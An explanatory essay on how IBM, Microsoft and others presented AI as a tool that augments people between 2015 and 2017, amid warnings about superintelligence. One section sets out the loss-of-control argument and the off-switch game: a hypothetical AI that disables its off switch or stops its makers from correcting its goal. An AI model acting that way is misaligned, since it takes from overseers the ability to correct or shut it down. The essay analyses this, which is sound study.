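# How technology companies presented AI as a tool that augments people, 2015–2017

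## What were people warning about, and what did "augmentation" and "tool" mean?

Between 2015 and 2017, IBM, Microsoft, Google and Facebook presented artificial intelligence (AI) to the public as a tool that extends what people can do and stays under their control. IBM preferred to call it "augmented intelligence". In September 2016 the four companies and Amazon announced the Partnership on AI, a joint body whose early agenda dealt mostly with the ethics of present-day systems. During the same years, several famous scientists and businesspeople, including a founder of Microsoft, warned that much more capable AI might escape human control and threaten humanity's survival.

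The warnings were about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, neither of which existed yet. AGI means a system that can do the full range of human cognitive work, and superintelligence means a system far better than the best humans at nearly all of it. The companies were mostly talking about products they could sell that year, and much of the confusion between the two sides comes from this difference in subject.

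### The warnings

The worry was already decades old in 2014, when new people took it up. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human minds far behind (quoted in Bostrom, *Superintelligence*, 2014).

On 1 May 2014, the British newspaper The Independent published *Stephen Hawking* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014), an article by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and by Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. They urged readers not to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction. They argued that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, and its long-term impact on whether anyone can control it at all. They complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit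 institutes was doing serious research on these questions.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed one of those institutes at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* two months later, and the book became the reference point for nearly all of the debate that followed. Its forecasts were less definite than its reputation suggests. Brundage (2015) reports in *Taking superintelligence seriously* that Bostrom saw a "fairly sizeable chance" of human-level machine intelligence by mid-century, with outcomes ranging from extremely good to human extinction. Brundage also noted that many newspaper rebuttals pointed to the limits of current AI and so missed the book's claim that the safety problem is hard enough to need work decades in advance.

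Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter that August and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". At a question session at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 24 October, Musk made the better-known remarks reported in Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). He guessed that AI was "our biggest existential threat", likened building it to "summoning the demon", and leaned towards some national or international oversight. By July 2017 he was pressing American state governors to regulate it. In December 2014 Hawking went further than the May article had, saying in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". Rollo Carpenter, who made the chatbot Cleverbot, said in the same report that he expected people to stay in charge "for a decently long time".

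Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, added his own warning on 28 January 2015 (Engadget, *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI*, 2015). In an answer to a Reddit user, reprinted in Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, he said machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which "should be positive if we manage it well". A few decades later, he said, their intelligence would be strong enough to be a concern. He did not understand "why some people are not concerned".

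Between Hawking's interview and Gates's answer, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks, issued a much milder open letter. It held a conference in Puerto Rico in early January 2015 and released the letter on the 11th. More than 70 researchers had signed by then, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and thousands followed. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) calls for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and mentions avoiding "potential pitfalls", but does not use the word "extinction". Its signatories include Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Peter Norvig of Google, the three founders of Google's DeepMind laboratory, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Guruduth Banavar of IBM.

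Not everyone who signed the letter agreed with Bostrom. Oren Etzioni, who ran an AI research institute in Seattle, signed it, but at the TED conference that March he rebutted Bostrom with the line "AI won't exterminate us", as Fortune reported. The letter also repeats, almost word for word, a sentence from the Hawking article about what humanity might achieve when its intelligence is "magnified by the tools AI may provide". So the people warning about AI were already describing it as a tool that magnifies human intelligence. They thought this described the benefits, but they did not think it settled whether AI was dangerous.

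Musk gave the institute $10 million for safety research within days of the letter. In December 2015, he and others launched OpenAI, a research organisation whose founders planned to spend up to $1 billion on AI work that they would share widely.

### The loss-of-control argument

Behind the slogans stood an argument that Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, had already set out in compact form. Step by step it goes like this:

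1. People build a very capable AI system and give it a goal. The system's intelligence does not determine what the goal is. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, including one as pointless as calculating digits of pi.
2. The goal as written differs from what its makers meant, because people leave out things they take for granted. Brundage repeats an example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong: a system with instructions to keep humans "safe and happy" might entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips.
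3. Some intermediate steps help with almost any goal. A system that stays switched on, keeps its goal unchanged and gathers resources is more likely to succeed, whatever it is trying to do. Bostrom calls this "instrumental convergence".
4. The makers notice their mistake and try to switch the system off or rewrite its goal. By the standard of the goal it has, either would mean failure, so the system has a reason to stop them.
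5. A system far more capable than its makers could manage to stop them.
6. The mistake then becomes permanent, and catastrophic if people or the resources they live on are in the way.

These steps don't involve consciousness, hatred or a survival instinct. Bostrom avoids the word "drive", and compares the system's reason for staying switched on to a person's reason for filing a tax return. Nobody has an urge to file one, but not filing gets in the way of most other plans. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in the same field, told the White House in 2016 that such systems may pursue their programmed goals "all too well". The US Chamber of Commerce, answering the same consultation, dismissed fears of rogue AI because they assumed that machines could become sentient. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* prints both replies. The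 Chamber was responding to the kind of AI seen in films rather than to the problem Soares described, a confusion that Musk's talk of a demon probably encouraged.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) gives a small mathematical model of step 4, in which a person can press a robot's off switch but the robot can disable it first. To use made-up numbers, suppose the robot is certain that its planned action is worth 10 to the person, and the person presses the switch by mistake one time in ten. Leaving the switch alone yields 9 on average and disabling it yields 10, so the robot disables it. Now suppose the robot thinks the action is equally likely to be worth 10 or minus 10, and the person can tell which. Going ahead regardless yields 0 on average, while letting the person decide yields 5, because the person stops the action when it would do harm. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch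 when it is unsure what people want, but a reason to disable it when it is sure, unless the person never errs. Russell sums up the problem as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", a line that *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) still uses to introduce it.

Critics mostly attacked step 5. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage cites, argued that intelligence is a bundle of many separate skills with no single way to improve them all, so one project was unlikely to get far ahead of the rest of the world. Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher on neural networks, suspected that growing complexity might limit machines as it limits humans. These are serious objections to a sudden takeover, but they are weaker against the earlier steps, which would hold even for a system only modestly better than people at achieving its goals. Bostrom acknowledges limits to his own paper. He shows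 that a very intelligent system could have badly chosen goals but doesn't estimate how likely this is, and he grants that the incentive to acquire unlimited resources may be weaker when there are rivals of similar power.

### What AI could do at the time

Hardly anything on sale in 2015 resembled the machine in that argument. The open letter lists the field's recent successes as speech recognition, image classification, autonomous vehicles, machine translation, legged locomotion and question-answering. Programs had become good at recognising pictures and speech by learning from large sets of examples. IBM's Watson had beaten two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. AlphaGo's win greatly impressed specialists, but neither system could do the other's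 task.

The main American society of AI researchers, the AAAI, told the White House that Watson and AlphaGo had created a "false perception" of general, human-level intelligence. The White House agreed in its October 2016 report. It saw a "broad chasm" between existing narrow AI and AGI, expected AGI to take at least decades, and concluded that worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. It also described many researchers' more positive view of AI systems as "helpers, assistants, trainers, and teammates of humans". A company that called its products tools in 2016 was therefore saying what most experts and the US government believed.

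The two sides gave similar timelines but disagreed about whether a danger decades away called for work now. The same White House report cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040, which roughly matches the "few decades" in Gates's answer.

### Augmentation and automation, tool and agent

The companies conflated two pairs of terms in their statements, and the example of a diagnostic program in a doctor's office shows the difference between them. Bostrom's book mentions that some such programs had already outperformed junior doctors at certain diagnostic tasks.

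Augmentation means using a machine to extend what a person can do, while the person still does part of the task. For example, a doctor examines a patient, a program suggests a rare disease the doctor had not thought of, and the doctor considers the suggestion. Automation means having a machine do a task that a person used to do. For example, a program reads a scan and issues the finding without a doctor looking at it.

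The words "tool" and "agent" describe how a program operates. A tool gives information or does a set task when asked and leaves decisions to its user, while an agent chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, brought this contrast into the debate about AI risk. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* gives the example of Google Maps, which plans routes far better than a person does without seeking to maximise anything. It shows the driver a route but, as LessWrong's *Tool AI* points out, does not drive the car. Similarly, a diagnostic tool only lists likely diseases, whereas a diagnostic agent with the goal of finding out what is wrong would order a blood test, read the result, decide that a scan should come next and book it.

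The two pairs combine freely:

| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | The program lists likely diseases when the doctor asks, and the doctor makes the diagnosis. | The program orders tests and chases results on its own, and the doctor makes the diagnosis and talks to the patient. |
| Automation | A receptionist types in the symptoms and passes on the program's answer, which used to be a doctor's work. | The program takes the history, orders tests, diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor. |

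A tool can put people out of work. If a program that only answers questions lets two radiologists get through the scans of ten, the hospital may dismiss the other eight, even though the program is still a tool. An agent, meanwhile, can work all day on a doctor's behalf without replacing the doctor. A company that promises augmentation is making a promise about work. That promise doesn't address the loss-of-control argument, which is about systems that pursue goals.

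In practice the lines blur. A busy doctor who accepts every suggestion on the screen is still, on paper, the one who decides.

### Near-term ethics and long-term safety

The people who worried about AI also formed two groups. One focused on near-term ethics, which concerns harms from systems already in use, such as bias, opacity, privacy loss and job loss. A typical case is a diagnostic program that misses heart disease in women because it learned mostly from men's records. The other group focused on long-term safety, which concerns how to keep much more capable future systems safe and controllable. This includes catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of a civilisation.

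*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) describes open hostility between the two camps. One side calls long-term fears overblown and a distraction from real problems, while some on the other side think their own problem is far more important than any current one. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, gave an early example of the first attitude in *The Myth Of AI* (2014). He called talk of an existential threat a "silly way of expressing anxiety" about technology, and pointed instead to translators who are not paid when translation software uses their work. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) notes that the boundary is partly artificial, and its own account of long-term issues includes race relations and international security. Still, the split existed, and a company or joint body with limited time and money could put most of its effort into one side.

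### Timeline, 2014–2017

- 1 May 2014: Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek publish their article in The Independent.
- 3 July 2014: Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appears, on the date that the EA Forum gives.
- 24 October 2014: Musk calls AI probably "our biggest existential threat".
- 11 January 2015: the Future of Life Institute issues its open letter.
- 28 January 2015: Gates sides with Musk on superintelligence.
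- 11 December 2015: Musk and others announce OpenAI.
- March 2016: AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol.
- 28 June 2016: Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publishes a set of rules for AI, which Boyle, in *Microsoft's CEO lays out his 10 Laws of AI*, reports the same day.
- September 2016: Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announce the Partnership on AI.
- October 2016: the White House publishes its report on the future of AI.
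- January 2017: IBM publishes principles that give augmenting human intelligence as the purpose of its AI.
- July 2017: Musk urges American state governors to regulate AI.

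## How did IBM come to call its AI "augmented intelligence"?

IBM had avoided the words "artificial intelligence" for some years before it settled on "augmented intelligence" in 2016. It had earlier used "cognitive computing", a marketing term for Watson and related products that learn from data and work with language. IBM was already selling "cognitive computing" when Hawking and Musk issued their warnings about AI in 2014, so those warnings cannot have been its original reason for avoiding "artificial intelligence".

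### From *Jeopardy!* to "cognitive computing"

Watson became famous in February 2011 by beating Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter on *Jeopardy!*, where the clues were full of puns and slang. Jennings added a joke to his last answer: "I, for one, welcome our new computer overlords" (quoted in Respectful Insolence's *IBM Watson not living up to hype*, 2017). The win was excellent publicity, but it was a slightly awkward start for a product that IBM meant to sell to the people it might outperform.

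In January 2014 IBM set up a business unit to sell Watson to companies. IBM used the term "cognitive computing" because AI "was deemed too strong a term at the time", according to KMWorld's *AI The issue is execution*. A trade magazine's recollection is weak evidence of what IBM's managers were thinking. But the unit opened about four months before Hawking's article in The Independent, so that article can't have been the reason for the term.

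IBM made a major push to promote cognitive computing in October 2015. Ginni Rometty, its chief executive, told a conference in Orlando that an "era" of cognitive business had begun, and on the same day IBM ran an eight-page insert in the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. AIwire's *IBM Promotes Era of Cognitive Computing* reports that a new consulting group of 2,000 people would help clients use Watson.

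John Kelly, who ran IBM Research, explained the theory in *Computing, Cognition, and the Future of Knowing*, an article for the Computing Research Association. He wrote that older computers follow explicit instructions and give definite answers, while cognitive systems learn from data and from interactions with people, and produce hypotheses and recommendations with probabilities attached. He said cognitive systems extended people's ability to understand complex systems without "either sentience or autonomy on the part of machines", and he called the result "augmented intelligence". IBM was therefore using the phrase as a description before it became the preferred name.

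Kelly also blamed Hollywood and the media for misunderstandings about AI, and he described the controversy as the latest round of an old debate between those who believe in progress and those who fear it. He wrote that scientists broadly agreed that the work should go ahead and that companies should do it responsibly. That is a fair summary of the open letter that his colleague Guruduth Banavar had signed in January 2015, but not of the dispute. Some of the letter's signatories wanted AI to go ahead and also thought that it might one day escape control, so they fit neither side of Kelly's division.

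### What Watson was

By 2015 IBM used the name "Watson" for a group of cloud services rather than a single machine. Rometty told the Orlando audience that Watson was 28 engines in the cloud, built on 50 technologies, and that it was "not a supercomputer" and "not one engine". Software developers could rent one of these services over the internet and build it into a product. One service turned speech into text, and another judged the mood of a customer's message. The services shared the brand of the machine that had won *Jeopardy!*, but a company that rented the speech service did not get that machine's ability to play the quiz.

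Some uses of Watson fitted the word "augmentation" well. In *Testimony of Dario Gil*, Gil (2017), IBM's vice president for AI, told a Senate subcommittee that Watson suggested possible deductions at the tax firm H&R Block while a human preparer worked through the return with the client. He also described an online gift adviser at 1-800-Flowers that asked shoppers about the occasion and the recipient and then proposed a bouquet. This is closer to automation, because a shop assistant used to do that work. Another product was somewhat like an agent. In October 2016 Rometty announced that Watson would come to General Motors cars, where it would learn a driver's habits. In Outlook Business' *IBM's Big Bet on Cognitive Intelligence*, she said "it knows your coffee, it orders it for you".

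Roger Schank, who had worked for about half a century on getting computers to understand language, objected to IBM's use of the word "cognitive". In *The fraudulent claims made by IBM about Watson and AI* (Education Outrage, 2015), he denied that IBM was doing cognitive computing at all. He argued that people use words only to get to ideas, whereas programs like Watson match key words and never reach the ideas.

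Schank's favourite example was a television advertisement in which Watson talks with Bob Dylan. Watson says it can read 800 million pages per second and that Dylan's themes include "time passes" and "love fades". "Watson is a fraud", Schank wrote in *Cognitive computing is not cognitive at all*, published by FinTech Futures, though he granted that crunching words might be worth something to some customers. He also worried about his own field, arguing in Education Outrage (2016) that nobody would pay for research on language understanding if the public believed IBM had already solved it.

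Ann Rubin, who was responsible for IBM's advertisements, had told the trade magazine Adweek that people needed them to understand the new world of cognitive computing. That explains the campaign but doesn't answer Schank's objection. IBM did not become more careful, either. In January 2017 it paid for an article in Defense One (2017), which distinguishes IBM's systems from those that try to replicate human cognition. A few lines later, the article claims that cognitive systems "reason by grasping underlying concepts". The labels "cognitive" and "augmented" fit together badly, because IBM was promising a machine that thinks while reassuring buyers that people would still do the thinking.

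### The submission to the White House

In the summer of 2016 the White House asked the public for views on AI. White House OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists IBM as respondent 146, with a short note from Banavar that points to a 2,000-word essay on IBM's website. In the passage that niepelt.ch's *Cognitive Computing* reproduces, IBM's researchers prefer the term "augmented intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". They use the first term for systems that enhance and scale human expertise, and the second for systems that attempt to replicate all of human intelligence.

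IBM used the term augmented intelligence for the general aim, cognitive computing for its "particular approach" to that aim, and Watson for what it sold.

The essay's closing section, which WRAL TechWire printed, says more bluntly that AI's benefits "far outweigh its risks", and that the risks are "often overstated" and in any case manageable. It recommends research, education and a fact-based public discussion. It also asks policymakers to make cognitive computing, the category in which IBM sold its products, the "main thrust" of AI policy.

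In the same section, IBM forecasts that cognitive systems will progress gradually from tool to assistant, then to collaborator, coach and mediator. Coaches and mediators do much more than answer when asked, so even in the document that made "augmented intelligence" official, IBM did not expect its systems to remain tools in the narrow sense.

Banavar (2016) introduced *Charting the Future of Artificial Intelligence* to IBM's customers that August by comparing AI to cash machines and car brakes, which people trust because they behave as expected. *Learning to trust artificial intelligence systems*, a longer white paper he wrote that September, explained why IBM changed its terminology. "Perhaps our biggest obstacle in quelling the general anxiety over artificial intelligence is semantic", Banavar wrote. He thought the term "artificial intelligence" wrongly suggested that the science was an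 attempt to copy human thought. "That is why IBM and others have chosen to use different language", he wrote.

Banavar then lists the "myths" behind the anxiety, starting with job losses, followed by the loss of privacy, and ending with AGI. He describes AGI as an autonomous, self-aware system with all human abilities "including consciousness", and calls it an extremely ambitious goal that science barely understands. The usual definition does not require consciousness, and adding that requirement makes it much easier to place AGI in the remote future.

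Yet the white paper is more thoughtful about control than its list of myths suggests. Banavar says that AI systems should act on values that match those of humans, and he admits that nobody yet knows which values to use or how to build them in. He considers two methods:

- Engineers could write the values down as fixed rules. This gives tight control but copes badly with uncertain situations.
- The system could learn values by watching what people do, for instance through inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that infers people's aims from their behaviour. The risk is that it misreads the behaviour or learns from skewed data.

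Banavar proposed combining them in an "ethics module" for each profession, which in medicine would start from the codes doctors already follow. This addresses the same problem as the second step of the loss-of-control argument, where the goal people write down differs from the one they meant. Banavar treated the problem as an engineering question about products for hospitals and banks. He did not connect it with AGI, which he had just listed as a myth, and he concluded that the far greater risk would be stifling the technology.

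### The principles of January 2017

On 17 January 2017, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Rometty presented three principles "for the cognitive era" under the headings purpose, transparency and skills. "We say cognitive, not AI because we are augmenting intelligence", she said, according to WRAL TechWire.

IBM's *Guiding ethics principles for the Cognitive Era* gives the principles in full. Under the transparency principle, IBM promised to disclose when and for what purposes it used AI, where the main data came from, and how it trained its systems. It also promised that clients would still own their business models and intellectual property. Under the skills principle, it promised to help students and workers learn to use cognitive systems and do the new jobs that would come with them.

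In its purpose principle, IBM makes a commitment and a prediction. It commits that the purpose of the AI it develops and applies "is to augment human intelligence", which outsiders can check against its products. It also predicts that cognitive systems "will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency". This prediction is not limited to IBM's systems and has no end date.

The final clause combines a forecast with a norm. IBM expected AI to become part of the processes and services "by which business and society function", and added that all of these "will and should remain within human control". Hardly anyone in the debate disputed that they should, but "will" is a prediction, and it covers systems that other companies build. IBM's prediction about agency makes this forecast look safe, because machines that can never act independently are easy to control. If machines can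 act independently, somebody has to work out how to control them. A later section examines whether the control claim holds.

IBM wrote that its position rested "not only on principle but also on science", though the text of the principles cites no research. IBM executives gave some reasons on other occasions.

Rometty came closest to a technical argument. At a Wall Street Journal conference in October 2016, Gerard Baker, the newspaper's editor, asked her about machines that might become more intelligent than humans. She replied that most of the worry about this came from talk of unsupervised learning, which "has not yet been solved". In unsupervised learning, a program finds patterns in data without people giving it the right answers. Watson used supervised learning, so people had to train it with examples and could not just give it data and tell it "Be a doctor".

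That was an accurate description of Watson, but it is weak support for the prediction, because researchers may later solve a problem they have not solved yet. Machines could also learn in other ways. AlphaGo, which had beaten Lee Sedol seven months earlier, had started from records of human games and then improved by playing against itself.

Banavar's point that the science of AGI was at a "supremely early" stage has a similar weakness. An immature science is a good reason to be unsure about what machines will eventually do, including whether they will ever have agency.

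In June 2017 David Kenny, the senior vice president in charge of Watson, wrote an open letter to the US Congress. He said that people who "actually do the science of machine intelligence" and apply it in business understand that it does not support the "fear-mongering". Gizmodo asked Stuart Russell about the letter for *IBM Is Clueless About AI Risks*. Russell thought its main claim was that IBM knew more about AI and economics than the "fearful prophets" it dismissed. The prophets he named included Alan Turing and Marvin Minsky, two founders of the field, so an appeal to people who do the science does not obviously favour IBM. He added that a nuclear engineer can reasonably think about meltdowns and study ways to prevent them.

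Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of Skype and of a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, singled out Kenny's statement that critical decisions require human judgement and that AI does not change this. "If things go well, then that's true", Tallinn said, but he added that it would first require hard work to make increasingly autonomous systems stop and hand such decisions back to people.

Francesca Rossi defended Kenny. She said that uninformed people, and some who should know better, were spreading unfounded fears that could lead to rules stifling responsible innovation. Gizmodo introduced her as a professor at the University of Padua, but she was also a researcher at IBM.

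IBM therefore had good grounds for saying that the Watson of 2017 was neither conscious nor an independent agent. But the warnings had called into question its prediction about future systems, and IBM backed that prediction with confidence and the authority of people who build products.

### Why IBM chose these words

IBM badly needed Watson to sell. Nusca (2016) reported in *IBM's CEO Thinks Every Digital Business Will Become a Cognitive Computing Business* that by June 2016 the company's revenue had fallen for 16 quarters in a row. Rometty called cognitive computing the biggest bet in IBM's 105 years. Outsiders could not easily judge its progress, because IBM did not publish Watson's revenue separately from that of its $18 billion analytics unit. A year later, in *Has IBM Watson's AI Technology Fallen Victim to Hype?*, Darrow (2017) still found the business results unclear.

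IBM was trying to sell to professionals, or at least to organisations that employed many of them. At a Watson event for industry analysts in May 2016, its demonstration featured a doctor and her cancer patient. Watson ranked combinations of treatments by effectiveness, strength of the research evidence, speed and convenience. *IBM's Watson Answers the Question* (Hoffenberg, 2016) reports that IBM's speakers said throughout the day that an "artificial intelligence" system would have told the doctor what to do, whereas a "cognitive" one gives her information and lets her decide. Rob High, Watson's chief technology officer, called this "augmented intelligence".

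Ranking treatments is not very different from choosing one, because the program has to do the same calculation for both and, as Hoffenberg notes, doctors will often make the choice that Watson suggests. The difference is who makes the decision and answers for it. Doctors care a great deal about that, and a hospital would have struggled to get its oncologists to welcome a machine that promised to overrule them. At the same event, IBM's speakers offered radiologists relief from drudgery, which is easier to sell to them than a replacement. The speakers described radiologists who burn out from looking at too many scans, and a program that would pick out the relevant images for them.

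On stage at Davos, IBM CEO Ginni Rometty said that Watson could in some instances spot cancer better than a panel of human experts. Fareed Zakaria of CNN asked what humans would do if a computer could do all that. Rometty quickly replied that AI would augment human work, not replace it, and added that she disliked the term "artificial intelligence" because it "carries some baggage with it" (Zillman, 2017, *At Davos, IBM CEO Ginni Rometty Downplays Fears of a Robot Takeover*).

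Some of that baggage came from the debate over AI's risks. To explain why the term might put people off, Hoffenberg mentions the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and quotes both Musk and Hawking. IBM's own people usually started with jobs. Banavar put employment first in his list of myths, and Rometty told Baker that the fears ranged from jobs to machines "with a mind of their own."

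The evidence suggests that the commercial motive came first and would have been enough by itself. IBM was avoiding "artificial intelligence" before the famous warnings, and its customers gave it a reason to keep doing so regardless of what Musk said. The warnings probably made "augmented intelligence" more attractive from 2015 onwards. They also explain the sentence about consciousness and independent agency, which the commercial motive does not. That sentence was for a public that had been reading about Hawking, since hospitals and banks did not need a promise that their software would not become conscious. However, all of this evidence comes from public statements, which companies choose carefully.

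### Watson in medicine

Cancer care was IBM's main example of augmentation. At Davos, Rometty said India had one oncologist for every 1,600 patients and would never close the gap without this technology, as IT World Canada's *IBM CEO assures us that AI won't attain consciousness* reports. The example doesn't fit well with the principle she was presenting, because a program that makes up for missing oncologists does some of their work.

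The most expensive project began in 2012 at the University of Texas's MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. The centre and IBM wanted to build an "Oncology Expert Advisor", which would apply Watson to the records of patients with leukaemia and lung cancer. Clinicians would then use the results to advise on care and match patients with clinical trials, according to ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017).

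MD Anderson shelved the project in late 2016. Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership* reports that the university's auditors put the cost at more than $62.1 million. Their review came out weeks after Rometty presented her principles. The centre had never put the system into use. No one had updated it to work with the hospital's new patient record system, so it could not read current patients' data, according to Open Minds' *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM*.

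Much of the audit concerned contracts. Lynda Chin, who led the project, had set up agreements with IBM and the consultancy PwC, most of them without competitive bidding, according to an article on MacSurfer. The auditors were reviewing procurement, so their findings are better evidence that the project was badly run than that the software was bad. A spokeswoman said in Xconomy's *UT's Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project* that the university was looking for new partners in "cognitive computing" for cancer, and that earlier partners, including IBM, could apply.

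Watson for Oncology was a separate product, which IBM developed with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and sold to hospitals around the world. Memorial Sloan Kettering described it as a system to support physicians "as they consider treatment options with their patients", which is almost exactly what the principles meant by augmentation. In September 2017 Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of STAT, a health news site, published an investigation of the product. They found that only a few dozen hospitals had adopted it and that it was still struggling to learn about different forms of cancer. Doctors outside the United States complained that its advice leaned towards American patients and methods of care. IBM had not run clinical trials to find out whether patients did better with it.

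This is more damaging than the Houston audit because it concerns Watson's advice itself. Doctors stayed in control, as IBM had promised, and could ignore Watson. But augmentation also requires that people do better with the machine than without it, and IBM had not shown that. The record supports Schank's complaint that IBM claimed too much for Watson. It also makes IBM's promise that Watson would not take over from doctors seem less impressive, since Watson had trouble advising them.

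Eponymous Pickle's *IBM and AI. An Abandonment of Watson?* (2021) noted that by February 2021 the Wall Street Journal was writing about IBM's "retreat" from Watson in health care and Schank had reposted his criticism from 2015. In January 2022 IBM announced that it was selling Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative.

### The wording since 2017

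The label outlasted the product. According to WRAL TechWire, Rometty told an interviewer at a later Davos that she still wished "it wasn't called artificial intelligence". When Gil summarised the principles for the Senate in December 2017, he included the purpose of augmenting human intelligence but left out the prediction about consciousness and agency.

The claim that systems will remain within human control is also missing from the principles that IBM publishes today. They state that the purpose of AI is "to augment – not replace – human intelligence", and the explanation that follows is about jobs and skills. The words "not replace" are new and strengthen the promise about work.

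IBM returned to the subject in *Augmenting Human Intelligence* (2023), published a year after ChatGPT appeared. The paper says that current AI systems "are not sentient, and do not create their own goals", without predicting whether this will remain true. It also admits two problems that IBM's 2017 principles had left out. People may follow a program's recommendation instead of their own reasoning, which psychologists call automation bias, and augmenting one employee may leave a colleague with nothing to do. In 2017 IBM had said that systems "will and should" stay under human control. The 2023 paper drops the prediction and says that AI "should be designed to include and balance human oversight".

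## How did Microsoft, Google and Facebook answer the warnings?

Microsoft, Google and Facebook kept using the term "artificial intelligence," which IBM was avoiding. Their executives and senior researchers replied to the warnings in interviews, speeches and short articles. The quality of their answers varied considerably. Microsoft was in the most awkward position because its co-founder agreed with Elon Musk.

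### Microsoft

Eric Horvitz, who headed Microsoft's main research laboratory, replied in January 2015, the same month the Future of Life Institute published the open letter he had signed. The BBC's *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief* reports that he raised the fear of losing control of some intelligent systems, then dismissed it: "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." He expected people to be "very proactive" about how they used AI. He also called AI the next, if not the last, "enduring competitive battlefield" for big IT companies, and said that over a quarter of his laboratory's resources already went into it. These two statements are in tension, because companies fighting over a market may find it harder to be careful.

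Horvitz gave a fuller answer that autumn in *Rise of Concerns about AI* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015), written with Thomas Dietterich, the president of the AAAI. The two noted that the people who feared for humanity's survival came "mostly from outside of computer science". Citing computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, they doubted that a machine could redesign itself repeatedly until it was superintelligent. Some problems require impractical amounts of time or memory as they grow, and a more intelligent machine would face the same requirements. This is a good reason to expect limits somewhere, but the theory doesn't place them near human intelligence, and Dietterich and Horvitz allowed that self-design might still bring "significant jumps in competencies".

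They also warned that an autonomous system of modest intelligence, not just a superintelligent one, could do great harm if people gave it control of large weapons systems, financial markets or equipment for making biological molecules.

Most of their article concerns five nearer risks:

- **Bugs.** Programmers make mistakes in AI software as in any other, and a system that learns is harder to check.
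- **Cyberattacks.** An attacker could change a system's behaviour by tampering with the data it learns from.
- **The "Sorcerer's Apprentice".** A system may follow an instruction too literally. A self-driving car with orders to reach the airport as quickly as possible might drive at 125 miles an hour.
- **Shared autonomy.** A person may have to take over from a machine at short notice without knowing what is going on. Airline accidents have happened this way when pilots took over from autopilots.
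- **Economic effects.** Automation may be part of the reason why typical wages have lagged behind economic output.

Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that many scenarios of out-of-control superintelligence are variations on the Sorcerer's Apprentice. They proposed a system that works out what people intend, stops to "ask for directions" when it is unsure, and stays open to correction. They therefore accepted the second step of the loss-of-control argument, the badly written goal, and treated it as an existing engineering problem. They judged the risk of losing control to be "very small and far in the future", but asked for deeper study of it, and for safety practices if that study found a significant risk. Linn (2015), in *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns*, a post on Microsoft's research blog, quotes their call to keep investigating loss of control.

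Two years later Horvitz sounded less patient, telling The Spinoff that the long-term questions were "getting way too much attention right now" and that he saw no reason why powerful intelligences "would be malevolent". But his own article had already shown that AI can be dangerous without being malevolent, using the example of a car driving at 125 miles an hour.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, came closest to IBM's language. O'Reilly's *Intelligent agents, augmented reality, and the future of productivity* (2016) quotes him as saying at a conference in 2015, "I definitely come from the point of view that it's augmentation". He thought AI was inevitable and that designers had to choose how to keep a "human-in-the-loop", a person who still takes part in what the system does.

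Slate published Nadella's main statement, *The Partnership of the Future*, on 28 June 2016. MSPoweruser's *Satya Nadella shares his thoughts on the future of artificial intelligence* reprints extracts in which he argued that human creativity and empathy could combine with a computer's ability to reason over large amounts of data. He mentioned HAL 9000, the rogue computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but wrote that the most productive debate "isn't one of good versus evil". Coppock's *Satya Nadella* quotes the passage in which he says the debate should be about the values of the people and institutions that create AI.

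Nadella proposed six rules for AI. It should assist humanity, be transparent, raise efficiency without destroying people's dignity, protect privacy, be accountable, and guard against bias. Most of these rules concern near-term ethics. The accountability rule comes closest to addressing the warnings, because it would require designs that let humans "undo unintended harm" and that allow for the unexpected. But Bostrom and Hawking worried about harm that nobody could undo. Good values among AI's makers wouldn't remove that risk either, since well-meaning people can still misstate a goal.

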